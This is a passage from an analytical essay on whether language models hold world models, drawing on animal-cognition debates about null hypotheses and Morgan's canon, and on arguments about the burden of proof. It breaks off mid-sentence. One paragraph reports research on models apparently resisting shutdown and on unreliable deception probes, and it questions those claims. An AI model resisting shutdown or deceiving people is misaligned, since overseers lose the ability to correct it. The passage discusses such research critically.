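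Anyone who counts Othello-GPT in favour of the presumption has to accept that a failure would have counted against it. The probabilities of success and failure add up to one, so if failure is equally likely with and without a world model, success is too, and neither result is evidence. In the calculation above, a reader certain that small networks are a guide gave failure a probability of 0.1 if the hypothesis is true and 0.91 if it is false. Had the experiments failed, this reader's probability for the hypothesis would have fallen from 0.20 to about 0.03.

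A version of the presumption that could fail has to name a subject, a required accuracy and a test. *From Word to World* comes close to this. Its claims concern particular text-based environments, and its test is whether agents succeed about as often in the model's simulation as in the real environment. They did, even when the layout changed or new kinds of room appeared. Similar claims could cover the disputed cases, with thresholds that are only examples:

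- **Streets.** After one ordinary detour in a well-documented city, the model still reaches the destination by real streets on 95% of trips. One map fitted to its earlier routes predicts its new mistakes better than a list of local rules does.
- **Stories.** After objects have changed places ten times, the model locates 95% of them correctly. Editing one object's location in the activations also changes the model's answers about who will find it and what its old container holds.
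- **Geography.** The model gives distances between towns in the same country to within 20% for nine pairs out of ten, including pairs that text rarely mentions together.
- **Pulleys.** The model judges systems with redundant pulleys as accurately as systems without them.

The taxi networks trained on shortest routes would fail a test like the one for streets, and the models that counted pulleys would fail the pulley test. How much accuracy to demand depends on how people want to use the model.

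### Partly inconsistent sketches

Van Duijn and colleagues extend their point about coverage from Othello to language models. They argue that people record only what they find worth describing, so models trained on those records form incomplete and partly inconsistent representations of the world.

*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) makes a similar judgement about agents, which combine a language model with tools and a program that controls it. It calls their world models implicit and fragmented, with components scattered across prompts, weights, stored data, tools and the controlling program. This is weaker support than it appears, because an agent can be fragmented in this way even if its language model represents some subject well.

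The evidence best fits a view between a patchwork of rules and a single simplified world model, in which a language model has several partly inconsistent sketches of the world. A single sketch can guide many predictions, as a simplified world model does, but a language model that draws on several will sometimes contradict itself, as GPT-4o did. This view may be out of date for the strongest models, since *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* found fewer contradictions in them.

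Coverage also can't be the whole explanation. The taxi network trained on random walks still lost track of its position, even though its training data included routes of every kind, and changes to the training objective have made some networks more coherent.

If the verdict is right, a capable language model probably has a usable simplified model of any subject that people describe often and in detail. Its models of neighbouring subjects are much less likely to be consistent with one another, and it is much less likely to have any model of things people rarely write down.

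## Null hypotheses and simplicity in older disputes about minds

If a language model has good world models of some subjects and none of others, people must decide what to assume about untested subjects. Ecologists and animal psychologists have faced similar decisions, and some settled them by calling one hypothesis "the null". The term comes from statistics, where there are good reasons to treat two hypotheses unequally.

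### The null hypothesis in an experiment

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* explains null hypotheses using crows that drop nuts onto roads and eat them once they have cracked. Suppose researchers test whether crows use cars as nutcrackers by counting how often the birds drop nuts when a car is approaching and when the road is empty. The counts will differ a little even if crows ignore cars, because of the season, the time of day and the distance to the nearest nut tree. The statistical null hypothesis is that such factors account for the whole difference. If these factors alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one less than 5% of the time, researchers usually reject the null hypothesis and conclude that cars matter.

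Researchers testing a null hypothesis can err by rejecting it when it is true (a false positive) or keeping it when it is false (a false negative). Bausman and Halina (2018) report in *Not Null Enough* that researchers typically hold the false-positive rate to 5% but tolerate a false-negative rate of 20%, and sometimes 30% or 40%.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed this kind of test, thought that mathematics could show how to control the two errors but not which one to control more strictly. In 1933 they compared this choice to the old problem of how many judges must agree to convict a prisoner. The answer depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, and on how much danger a freed criminal poses. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court that wants to minimise expected harm should convict only when the probability of guilt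 is above 10/11, or about 91%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch proposed treating a whole order of animals as sentient if at least one species in it shows at least one credible sign of sentience, because wrongly denying sentience could allow a great deal of suffering. Two critics agreed that the consequences matter but disagreed about the threshold. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, one thought it too low, and the other thought it too high for animals that show several weak signs but no single credible one.

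A more common justification today is that the null is the hypothesis of "no effect", and that scientists should not posit effects without need. Bausman and Halina think this misdescribes the practice, and that researchers favour the null because it represents noise they already know about and have measured. Nobody doubts that seasons affect crows, and the variation among occasions of the same kind shows by how much. The open question is whether cars have an effect beyond this.

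For the same reason, keeping the null usually counts as a failure to find an effect, not as a discovery that there is none. If the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, it will fail to reject the null 95% of the time when there is no effect and 20% of the time when there is one. A failure to reject therefore favours "no effect" by a ratio of 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75. If the chance of detecting a real effect is only 30%, the ratio falls to 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.4, which is hardly evidence.

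### Two theories that became nulls

Ecologists have traditionally explained why some species in a community are common and others rare by pointing to differences in how species use and compete for resources. Stephen Hubbell proposed a neutral theory instead, in which every individual has the same chances of reproducing, dying, migrating or giving rise to a new species, whatever species it belongs to. The theory attributes the whole pattern to chance changes in numbers, immigration and the formation of new species.

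Hubbell called this a null hypothesis because it leaves out competition between species with different abilities. He argued in 2006 that once neutral models fit the data acceptably, the burden of proof shifts to anyone who thinks a more complex theory is necessary.

Animal psychologists had a similar dispute over chimpanzees. *Snipping or Editing* (Andrews 2016) describes an experiment in which Brian Hare and colleagues released a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee into a room with food. Dominant chimpanzees don't let subordinates take their food. The subordinate avoided food that the dominant could see, or had seen someone hide, and went for food that the dominant hadn't seen. Hare and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees understand what others can see, an ability called mindreading.

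Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues preferred a behaviour-reading account. A chimpanzee might follow a rule such as "if there is a clear line from a rival's eye to the food, the rival will defend it", without any idea that the rival sees. They called this account the null because it omits one step, the inference to a mental state. In 2007 Derek Penn and Povinelli wrote that researchers must refute the null before they can have any evidence for mindreading in animals. They also concluded that the available evidence suggests animals represent only what they can observe.

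Bausman and Halina find the same two-part strategy in both disputes. Under this strategy, researchers must reject the null before accepting a rival explanation, and if they can't reject it, they should accept it as the best explanation. Bausman and Halina call a hypothesis treated this way outside a statistical test a pseudo-null. Calling a hypothesis "the null" can also count against it. They cite the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, who found evolutionary biologists using the label for a rival theory to suggest that good science would eventually reject it.

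### Why the statistical reasoning doesn't carry over

Researchers who test chimpanzees use statistical nulls, but these concern factors like the order of the trials and the position of the food. After researchers reject these nulls, mindreading and behaviour-reading remain as rival explanations of an effect that everyone accepts. Behaviour-reading also makes no prediction about how the data will vary. Its defenders have usually waited for a result and then suggested a rule that would produce it.

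A defender could reply that behaviour-reading deserves special treatment because everyone accepts that chimpanzees learn from behaviour. Bausman and Halina answer that the hypothesis also requires chimpanzees to have exactly the rules that would let them succeed in each experiment, and whether they do is disputed. Defenders have seldom looked for evidence of those rules because they thought a null hypothesis needed none.

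The same reply fails in ecology. Chance, immigration and the formation of new species affect communities, but so does competition, and nobody knows in advance which of them matter in a given forest. The ecologist David Tilman spent almost 40 years developing a theory that starts from competition alone, to see how much it could explain. He could have called competition the null hypothesis with about as much justification as Hubbell had for his.

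Defenders of pseudo-nulls might turn to model selection theory, the study of how to choose among mathematical models that differ in complexity. Hirotugu Akaike showed that a model with many adjustable numbers, or parameters, may fit existing data well but predict new data badly. His criterion scores a model as

2*k* − 2 ln *L*,

where *k* is the number of parameters and *L* is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model. The lowest score wins. An additional parameter is therefore worthwhile only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable. If a null has fewer parameters and fits equally well, this gives an empirical reason to prefer it.

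Bausman and Halina give three answers. Akaike's criterion picks the best of the models on offer, all of which may be bad. It also counts parameters rather than causes. The neutral model has three parameters and an older model based on competition between species has two, so the criterion would penalise the neutral model more, even though it posits fewer causes.

Their last answer is that the criterion can't distinguish between mechanisms that predict the same data. Drew Purves and Stephen Pacala imagined two communities whose members could never survive in each other's habitat, and supposed that the neutral theory held within each. They proved that the theory would then also accurately describe the combined community, although species differences strongly determine which species live where. The two explanations have the same equations, so they get the same score. Hubbell still said that the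 burden of proof fell on the more complex theory, so he can't have been relying on a count of parameters.

Bausman and Halina recommend comparing the rivals on equal terms. Someone who prefers the neutral theory because it is simple should say so and explain why its simplicity matters more than its limited scope. The theory can't explain, for example, why one type of tree grows in the same temperature belt on several continents. Someone who thinks the theory was more probable to begin with should give evidence for that. Their argument removes one bad reason for a default, the mistaken belief that statistics justifies it. It doesn't show that either pseudo-null is false, or that no default could ever be reasonable.

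### Morgan's canon

The best-known rule for deciding between explanations of animal behaviour is older than the statistical null hypothesis. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), Conwy Lloyd Morgan wrote that we should never attribute an action to a "higher psychical faculty" if we can attribute it to one that "stands lower in the psychological scale". His dog could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. It had first lifted the latch by accident and then learned to repeat the movement, so its success didn't show that it understood latches.

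Psychologists soon treated the canon as a rule in favour of simple explanations, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on the canon reports that this is still the dominant reading. Morgan rejected this reading in the same chapter as the canon. He thought it was often simpler to suppose that an animal reasons as people do, and warned that simplicity is "no necessary criterion" of truth. For example, a sudden crack in the Earth's crust would be a simpler explanation of the Grand Canyon than long erosion by a river, but it is wrong. Thomas, in *Morgan's Canon* (2019), says the canon has been misrepresented for at least twelve decades.

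Morgan's own argument for the canon was evolutionary. Higher faculties evolved from lower ones, so an animal may have only the lower ones, and we shouldn't assume it has the higher ones without good reason. He added that the canon doesn't apply when there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty.

In *Against Morgan's Canon*, Fitzpatrick distinguishes four rules that later writers have drawn from the canon and proposes a replacement he calls Evidentialism. The table shows what researchers would do under each when a higher and a lower explanation fit the evidence equally well.

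| Rule | What to do |
|---|---|
| Prohibitive canon | Reject the higher explanation, whatever evidence might turn up later |
| Conservative canon | Accept the lower explanation for now |
| Restraining canon | Don't accept the higher explanation, but don't necessarily accept the lower one |
| Cautionary canon | Remember that researchers have often been too quick to accept higher explanations |
| Evidentialism | Accept neither until the evidence favours one |

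The conservative canon closely resembles the strategy that Bausman and Halina criticise. Fitzpatrick objects that the canon draws a conclusion from a lack of evidence. It can also discourage research. Karl von Frisch needed decades to show that honeybees dance to tell one another where food is. Throughout that time, a lower explanation was available, that bees follow the scent of returning foragers. Fitzpatrick suspects that von Frisch would have missed the dance if he had accepted that explanation.

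The philosopher Elliott Sober has spent much of his career on when such rules are justified. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on Ockham's razor, the principle that we shouldn't posit more than we need, explains that he separates two versions of it. Let A be the claim that a chimpanzee reads behaviour and B the claim that it also reads minds. If A is enough to explain the data, we assert A under both versions. Under the razor of silence we then say nothing about B, while under the razor of denial we deny it.

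The razor of silence is safe because A can't be less probable than A and B together. The razor of denial isn't always safe. If A has a probability of 0.9, and B has a probability of 0.7 given A, then "A and B" has a probability of 0.63 and "A but not B" only 0.27, so someone who denies B because A is sufficient would be choosing the less likely of the two.

Sober reads Morgan's canon as a razor of denial, a rule for denying that an animal has a higher faculty when a lower one can explain its behaviour, although Fitzpatrick finds that Morgan sometimes used it only to withhold judgement. Denying the higher faculty requires a further argument, and Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, think that Morgan had one. His argument assumes that an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new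 advantage. If a dog can already open gates by trial and error, understanding latches would not help it open them, so natural selection would not have favoured that understanding for opening gates.

The argument depends on those assumptions. A faculty could have evolved because it helped with some other task, or as a by-product. Both assumptions also concern evolved animals, so anyone who applies the canon to language models needs different assumptions to support it. This fits Sober's general view that simplicity makes a hypothesis more plausible only given particular background assumptions, which have to be defended case by case.

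### Simplicity on both sides

The primatologist Frans de Waal used simplicity to argue for the richer explanation of animal behaviour. Humans and chimpanzees both comfort their young, and humans do so because they feel empathy. If a common ancestor felt empathy too, it had to evolve only once. If chimpanzees comfort their young for some other reason, evolution produced similar behaviour by two different mechanisms. De Waal called the refusal to recognise humanlike traits in animals *anthropodenial*, the opposite error to anthropomorphism, which attributes such traits where they don't exist. Shared ancestry makes chimpanzee empathy more probable but, as the Open Encyclopedia points out, not necessarily probable overall.

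Comparisons with people can also go wrong when researchers measure animals against an exaggerated picture of human thought, and then conclude that animals lack something that people often lack too. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this *anthropofabulation*. The participants who told Studdiford and Lupyan that stew on a table would get warmer when someone turned on the stove would have failed many tests of causal understanding. Anthropofabulation makes a sceptical default seem to set a higher standard for animals than for people.

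The chimpanzee dispute shows most clearly how different kinds of simplicity conflict. Behaviour-reading posits fewer kinds of mental state than mindreading. But Michael Tomasello and Josep Call point out that it seems to need a new rule for each experiment, whereas mindreading explains them all in the same way. Suppose that an ability to represent what others see is as complex as 50 rules. A separate rule for each situation is then the simpler hypothesis if there are ten situations to explain, but the single ability is far simpler if there are a thousand, even though it posits a richer inner state.

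Model selection theory doesn't justify the canon here. Sober (2009), in *Parsimony and models of animal minds*, describes the canon as a preference for parameters that involve only lower-level mental states, whereas Akaike's criterion penalises the number of parameters, whatever their kind. Sober thinks model selection helps explain why a unified theory is better than a fragmented one, which favours mindreading in this dispute, provided that behaviour-reading is fragmented.

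Sober also proposed a way to find out. In one experiment, chimpanzees could steal food through a transparent or an opaque tunnel, and mostly chose the opaque one. In another, they could use a noisy or a silent trapdoor, and mostly chose the silent one. Sober suggested giving each chimpanzee both tasks close together. If chimpanzees follow two unrelated rules, success at one should make no difference to the chance of success at the other. If 70% succeed at each, about 49% should succeed at both. If a single belief about what the person will notice guides both choices, the figure should be higher. (Differences in hunger or attention could also raise it, so the experiment would need to control for them.)

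Andrews objects that behaviour-readers might pass this test too. A chimpanzee could group seeing and hearing together under the idea of being detected, and detection doesn't require a mind, since litmus paper can detect an acid. If the chimpanzee had learned that it gets food when it goes undetected and loses food when it is detected, it would do well or badly at both tasks together, as a mindreader would.

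She makes a similar objection to a proposed experiment with goggles. A chimpanzee tries on a transparent red pair and an opaque blue pair, then chooses whether to steal from someone wearing red goggles or someone wearing blue ones. If it picks the person in blue, it may understand that this person can't see, or it may only have learned that blue goggles make it hard to do things.

These objections make behaviour-reading much harder to refute, and they weaken its claim to be the default. If its defenders can add a new concept whenever an experiment goes against them, nobody will ever reject it. The rule that we should accept it until someone rejects it would then settle the dispute before any experiment took place.

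### The case for a sceptical default

There are better arguments for a sceptical default than simplicity. One is that people see minds very readily. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of three moving geometric shapes, and almost every viewer described it in human terms, with the shapes chasing or fighting one another. Early in the twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans tapped out answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof and convinced many observers that he could calculate. He was responding to small movements that his questioners made without realising it.

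Impressive behaviour is also weak evidence about its cause. Clatterbuck (2018) endorses Daniel Dennett's point that few if any single actions require sophisticated thought, because simple processes can produce sophisticated-looking behaviour in the right circumstances. It seems sensible to ask for more evidence before accepting a higher faculty if observers tend to overestimate minds and almost any action has a simple explanation. Fitzpatrick quotes one defender of the canon who argues that it forces psychologists to design better experiments.

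Fitzpatrick replies that psychologists have been biased in the other direction too. For decades, fear of anthropomorphism, rather than evidence, led many of them to assume that conditioning could explain all animal behaviour. Since nobody had to defend this assumption, it received little scrutiny. The psychologist Randy Gallistel has argued that the traditional models can't explain even the standard conditioning experiments.

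People's readiness to see minds is mainly a reason to distrust their impressions. Suppose that people see a mind in 95% of the things that have one and in 80% of the things that don't. Their impression is then weak evidence, because they are only about 1.2 times as likely to see a mind when there is one as when there isn't. A count of how many chimpanzees chose the opaque tunnel doesn't depend on such impressions, so it would be a mistake to discount it for the same reason. The bias can still affect which experiments people run and how they interpret them. The philosopher Mike Dacey recommends correcting for it directly, for example by having researchers imagine intelligent behaviour in animals they are unlikely to humanise, such as insects.

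A sceptic can also appeal to how common each ability is. Researchers have found associative learning, or learning to link one event with another, in nearly all vertebrates and in some invertebrates, including honeybees and cuttlefish. If an animal is already known to learn this way, it makes sense to rule out associative learning before crediting the animal with a rarer ability. The philosopher Irina Mikhalevich warns that associative learning may be less widespread than it seems, because researchers who use it to explain every ambiguous result will overcount it.

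Even an accurate count would not support the same default for every animal. A fruit fly's brain is probably too small for it to think about its own thoughts, so it is reasonable to start out sceptical that flies can do this. Chimpanzees are closely related to humans, who certainly can, so the same degree of scepticism about chimpanzees is much harder to defend.

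## Who should carry the burden of proof about language models

Ancestry makes some abilities more likely in chimpanzees than in fruit flies, but a language model has no ancestors to reason from. People who argue about its world model have looked for other reasons to put the burden of proof on their opponents. Some think the models' achievements have shifted the burden to those who deny their abilities. Others think good statistical or engineering practice keeps it on whoever claims an ability.

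### The mimicry trap

Gilestro, a neurobiologist whose laboratory studies insect cognition, argues that the burden of proof has moved. In the "mimicry trap" of his title, people are sure in advance that a certain kind of being lacks an ability. When such a being does something that would normally count as evidence of the ability, they accept that it happened but call it imitation, and they would say the same whatever the being did.

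One of Gilestro's cases is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston. In 1772 printers refused to publish her poems because they didn't believe an African woman could have written them. Eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned her and signed a statement that she had written them. Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet, without saying what kind of poem would have changed his mind. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the reasoning and is not likening the wrongs done to enslaved people to anything in the debate about machines.

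He makes five claims, which he orders from the most secure to the most contestable:

1. Some arguments against machine intelligence are unfalsifiable, because the people who make them can't say what evidence would change their minds.
2. People have reasoned in the same way about other people and about animals.
3. Several influential arguments about language models follow this pattern, including the argument that a system that only predicts tokens can't reason.
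4. What researchers know about language models' behaviour and internal workings is incompatible with the view that they are crude mimics.
5. Anyone who flatly denies that language models are intelligent therefore owes evidence.

Gilestro's main example of the third claim comes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who holds that intelligence requires processing meanings and that language models process only the form of text. If both premises are true, language models aren't intelligent, however well they perform. Gilestro offers to withdraw the charge if Floridi or a defender says what would show that a model processes meanings.

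To avoid the trap, a sceptic has to name a criterion that meets three conditions. It must be *operational*, meaning that someone could in principle run the test and measure the outcome. It must be *consistent*, meaning that a person or an animal meeting it would also count as evidence. And the sceptic must set it *in advance* and agree to change the verdict if a system meets it.

Many sceptics about world models already do something like this. Vafa and colleagues' coherence tests give definite scores, and the Othello network trained on random games came close to passing them. People who presume a world model should meet the three conditions too, which would require them to say which failures would make them give up that presumption. Gilestro similarly suggests asking which failures would justify lowering the default estimate of a system's intelligence.

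Under the consistency condition, the same result can still be strong evidence about a person and weak evidence about a model. Suppose 95% of those who understand contract law pass an exam, whether they are people or models. Among those who don't understand it, 5% of people pass but 50% of models do, because the models have memorised similar questions. Passing then multiplies the odds of understanding by 19 for a person but by only 1.9 for a model. Giving the results different weight isn't prejudice, because the criterion is the same for both.

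Ludwig and colleagues call the mistake of ignoring this difference "anthropomorphic generalization". People expect a model that does very well in a chemistry exam to handle other chemistry problems, as a person with that mark would. However, one language model could reliably calculate (9/5)*x* + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed on (7/5)*x* + 31. Gilestro agrees that researchers should check for memorised answers, but objects to sceptics who dismiss every success as memorisation without saying how anyone could rule it out.

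### The argument against hidden essences

Gilestro puts part of his case in terms of probability. Let *I* be the claim that a system is intelligent, *B* the evidence from its behaviour and *M* the evidence about its internal mechanism. By Bayes' rule,

P(*I* | *B*, *M*) ∝ P(*B*, *M* | *I*) × P(*I*),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Some sceptics accept all the evidence but say that the system lacks "real" understanding, which Gilestro calls *E*. If *E* makes no difference to behaviour or mechanism, the evidence is equally probable with and without it. A reader who starts by giving *E* a probability of 0.05 will still be at 0.05 after any number of experiments. Gilestro concludes that *E* serves only to protect the verdict the sceptic started with.

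The mathematics is sound, but it counts equally against an enthusiast who says that a model does have *E*. It also doesn't support a presumption of world models, because a world model, unlike a hidden essence, affects what probes can read and what edits do. The argument only answers one poor objection, that a network could pass every probing and editing test and still lack a "genuine" world model.

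Gilestro is also inconsistent about where evidence about mechanism enters the calculation. He includes it in the prior probability when he discusses Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation, but the formula above includes it in the likelihood. Either works if the evidence is counted only once. Suppose the odds of intelligence start at 1 to 4, evidence about mechanism multiplies them by 3, and evidence about behaviour multiplies them by 4. The odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. Counting the evidence about mechanism in both places would give 9 to 1, or 0.90. As before, multiplying the factors assumes that the two kinds of evidence are independent.

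### Intelligence and world models

Gilestro uses "intelligence" to mean functional intelligence, the capacity to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, especially new ones, through flexible and appropriate behaviour. This is different from having a world model. Othello-GPT has a model of its board but almost no intelligence in this sense, and a large enough patchwork of heuristics might be quite intelligent without any single model of its subject. Evidence that a system is intelligent therefore doesn't show whether it has a simplified world model or a patchwork of heuristics.

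Gilestro's argument also concerns different systems. He says that his strongest claims are about language models with tools, memory and feedback, and that very few of his claims apply to base models, which have had only their initial training on text. But the case for presuming a world model starts from small networks trained only to predict the next token, and base models are the large networks most like them. His conclusion therefore can't strengthen the inference from those small networks to large ones.

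He concludes that scepticism was a reasonable default while artificial systems showed few signs of intelligence, but stopped being reasonable once researchers looked inside them and didn't find the look-up tables they might have expected. In his view, blanket denial is now a substantive claim that needs its own evidence. He does not object to "disciplined agnosticism", the position of someone who is undecided about a specific question and says what would settle it.

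The equivalent blanket denial about world models would be that no language model has a world model of anything. The edits to Othello-GPT's board and T5's beakers are direct evidence against that, so rejecting it doesn't require a rule about the burden of proof. Gilestro's argument does not shift the burden to someone who claims only that a particular chatbot has no usable model of pulleys, because that isn't a blanket denial. The absence of look-up tables doesn't do much to shift it either, because the chatbot could still be using a patchwork.

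### Checking the answers instead

Ludwig and colleagues, who are economists, treat language models as black boxes and ask what a researcher must do before using the models' output. Their advice depends on how the researcher will use it.

A researcher who wants to use a language model to forecast outcomes from text has to make sure that the model didn't see the test cases in training. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o short descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016 and asked whether each had passed. It was right 91.2% of the time for the House and 92.5% for the Senate. Because so few bills pass, answering "no" every time would have been right slightly more often, 92.6% and 94.0% of the time. When given half of each description, GPT-4o completed 344 of them word for word, a sign that it had seen them in training. It still completed 330 when the researchers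 told it to ignore anything after the bill's date.

A researcher who wants a model to label texts, for example by sorting bills into policy areas, should also have experts label a small sample and use it to correct the model's errors. Suppose the model labels 30% of all bills as health policy. In the sample, it labels 32% that way, while the experts label 26%. The model overcounts by 6 percentage points in the sample, so the simplest correction lowers the estimate for all bills to 24%. Ludwig and colleagues found that, without such a sample, changing the model or the wording of the prompt could change the size of an estimated effect and even reverse its direction.

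This puts the burden of proof on whoever relies on the answers, but it isn't evidence against world models. Ludwig and colleagues' warning that errors may not be random noise is compatible with a *simplified* world model, which should produce related errors. Checking a sample of answers is good advice whether the errors come from an inaccurate world model or a patchwork of heuristics.

A sample can't show how the model will do on cases unlike those in it. If a researcher checks the model on bills from the 1990s and then uses it on bills about cryptocurrency, it matters again whether the model represents how legislation works.

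### Trust without a theory

In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) makes an engineer's case for scepticism. He argues that engineers trust a device because they have a manageable theory of how it works and tests have confirmed that theory. He imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. It passes 120 tests, but this doesn't assure us that the next multiplication will be right, because any entry in the table could be wrong. He thinks the same problem applies to neural networks. The only full theory of one is a list of billions of weights, so passing a test shows only that the network passed that test.

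This is too pessimistic about testing. If a tester picks the 120 multiplications at random from those the program will have to do, and the program gets them all right, the tester can be 95% confident, without any theory of the program, that it fails on fewer than about 2.5% of the rest. But the tester can't guarantee that any particular answer will be right, and the figure doesn't apply if an opponent chooses the questions, as the adversary did with the chess networks. Worden's demand for a theory is reasonable where one rare failure would be a disaster, but excessive for most everyday uses.

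Worden also states outright that today's language models have no world model and contain patterns of words rather than facts. But he also holds that nobody understands how a neural network works, and if that is so, he can't rule out that it contains a world model. He adds that digital electronics fully explains what happens inside the computer, but it also fully explains what happens inside a satellite navigation device, which contains a map.

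His other evidence comes from models' behaviour. He attributes hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) partly to the lack of a world model. A model could have a good map of Europe and still invent a reference to a book, so hallucinations are weak evidence about any particular subject. He also writes that a language model can't finish a game of chess within the rules, but the general-purpose models with ratings above 2000 can. Gilestro's conclusion does apply here, since Worden denies that any current model has a world model and offers little evidence for that denial.

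### Evidence that matches the claim

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a more careful case for demanding evidence. They review research that describes the failures of AI systems in human terms, such as deception or self-preservation. The review isn't about world models, but the researchers it covers also have to infer something internal from what a system does.

Gupta and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows what a model does under stated conditions. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour has some effect, such as misleading users. Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour occurs, and it requires interventions and tests of other explanations. The evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim, so not every study has to go through all three.

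They give several examples of claims that go beyond the evidence. Probes that other researchers had trained to detect deception often reacted to honest text too, such as sarcasm or a translation of someone else's lie. Some models appeared to resist being shut down, but a later investigation traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same set of answers in different ways, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

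By this standard, a researcher needs only behavioural evidence to report that a model located objects correctly in 95% of stories. The researcher would have to intervene on the model's activations to claim that it used a world model. Sceptics who claim that it used a patchwork of heuristics need the same kind of evidence, because they are also making a claim about the model's internal workings.

A failed intervention wouldn't prove the sceptic right either. Gupta and colleagues point out that the direction in the activations that best predicts a behaviour can differ from the one that best changes it. So if an edit to a story's hidden state has no effect, the researcher may have edited the wrong direction.

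### Seven kinds of parrot

Much of the argument about the burden of proof uses the phrase "stochastic parrot", which comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. They described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. In *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, David Manheim finds at least seven different claims that people make with the phrase. The table gives his verdict on each claim and adds whether evidence of a world model would count against it.

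| Version | Claim about language models | Manheim's verdict | Would a world model count against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | They only chain tokens together, using statistics from the training text | Dead | Yes |
| Optimization artifact | Their competence is brittle and will collapse in unfamiliar situations | Ill or dead | Yes, if the world model holds up there |
| Unreasoning | They lack the internal processes that make up reasoning | Ill or dead | Partly, depending on the processes |
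| Frozen | They can't revise their beliefs | Dead | Partly, if the world model changes as they read |
| Teleological | They have no goals of their own | Ill | No |
| Social normative | They can't be answerable for what they write | Caged and unkillable | No |
| Spiritual | They lack consciousness, a soul or something else that computation can't supply | Unkillable | No |

Manheim uses Andrew Critch's term "conflationary alliance" for people who appear to agree because they use the same words for different claims. A critic whose claim about brittleness has failed can retreat to a claim about accountability without seeming to change position.

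His verdict on the Markovian version needs a qualification. A Markov chain is a process in which the next step depends only on the current state. A language model is technically a Markov chain if the state is all the text it can process at once, but that doesn't explain how it computes the probabilities. The claim that it simply looks up how often one sequence followed another is false. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens, so a model constantly has to continue sequences that were never in its training text.

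A commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* doubts that Bender and colleagues ever meant to equate language models with Markov chains, and thinks the list lacks a version about grounding, the connection between words and the things they refer to. The commenter also suggests separating descriptive claims from prescriptive ones. For example, "Nothing can learn a language without taking part in social life" could be a theory that a capable model would refute, or a decision not to count anything a model does as using language.

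People can likewise agree that a language model has a "world model" while meaning different things by it. One person may mean that a probe can read a fact from the activations, and another that the model could simulate a city. The dispute over stochastic parrots was already partly about world models in 2023, when Feuillade-Montixi and Peigné argued in *The Stochastic Parrot Hypothesis is debatable for the last generation of LLMs* that GPT-4 probably had one, citing among other evidence its ability to recognise a lamp from the code for drawing it. A commenter replied that "world model" was as vague as "true understanding", and asked why knowing that one token often follows another shouldn't count as a world model.

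By the informal definition, knowledge of which tokens follow one another is by itself only a model of text, not of the city the text describes. But the question was fair, and people who claim that a language model has a world model should be ready to answer it.

Other commenters agreed that one of the sceptics' predictions had failed, Bender and Koller's claim that a model trained only on text could not complete "three plus five equals". They disagreed about whether any model had refuted the story of the octopus and the bear, partly because the story doesn't specify exactly what the octopus had read or what a good answer would be.

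If each side states its claim this precisely, neither is presumed right by default, but some claims are still more likely than others. A reader might reasonably give a probability of 0.9 to the claim that a large model represents roughly where European capitals are, and 0.1 to the claim that it can simulate the path of a spilled drink.

### Whether a world model would settle meaning

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) defends something close to the social normative version. He relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom's inferentialism, which explains meaning by the role a statement plays in giving and asking for reasons. If a woman tells her neighbour that a bridge is closed, she commits herself to the claim that no one can drive across it. The neighbour can ask how she knows and blame her if she is wrong. According to Brandom, people constantly keep track of what others have committed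 themselves to and what they are entitled to say.

Fenoglio argues that language models produce sentences that people can use in this practice, but that the models don't take part in it. People judge whether an output is correct, bear the responsibility for acting on it, and decide whether it counts for anything. He thinks this holds however capable a model is. In his view, a world model would be "a representation without a practice", so a richer one would bring the system no closer to meaning.

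Fenoglio also says that no behaviour could show that a system takes part, because taking part depends on the system's position among people. Although this resembles the criteria Gilestro rejects, it isn't a hidden essence, because a position among people can be checked. Passing a law exam doesn't make someone a judge, and no brain scan could show that a person is one, but it is easy to find out whether someone has been appointed. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system the relevant position. If they did, we would find the evidence in the institutions, not in the network.

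For the same reason, his argument doesn't bear on whether a network has a world model. If researchers edit a network's representation of Lyon, its estimates of distances may or may not change correctly, whether or not anyone holds it to account. Fenoglio might reply that people still decide which features a good map should keep, much as he argues that engineers decide what is relevant for AI systems designed around world models. They do, but a map can still get those features wrong, just as a thermometer can give the wrong temperature even though people chose the Celsius scale.

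The argument matters for responsibility. If a chatbot with an excellent model of the human body recommends a dangerous dose, Fenoglio would hold the people who deployed it or acted on its advice accountable. Someone who accepts his view can presume that the chatbot has a world model without concluding that it means what it writes.

### When the default should depend on the costs

People often need to act before they know whether a model has a world model of some subject. Let *p* be the probability that it does, *a* the cost of wrongly accepting this hypothesis, and *b* the cost of wrongly rejecting it. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a*, and rejecting has an expected cost of *pb*. It is therefore better to act on the hypothesis when

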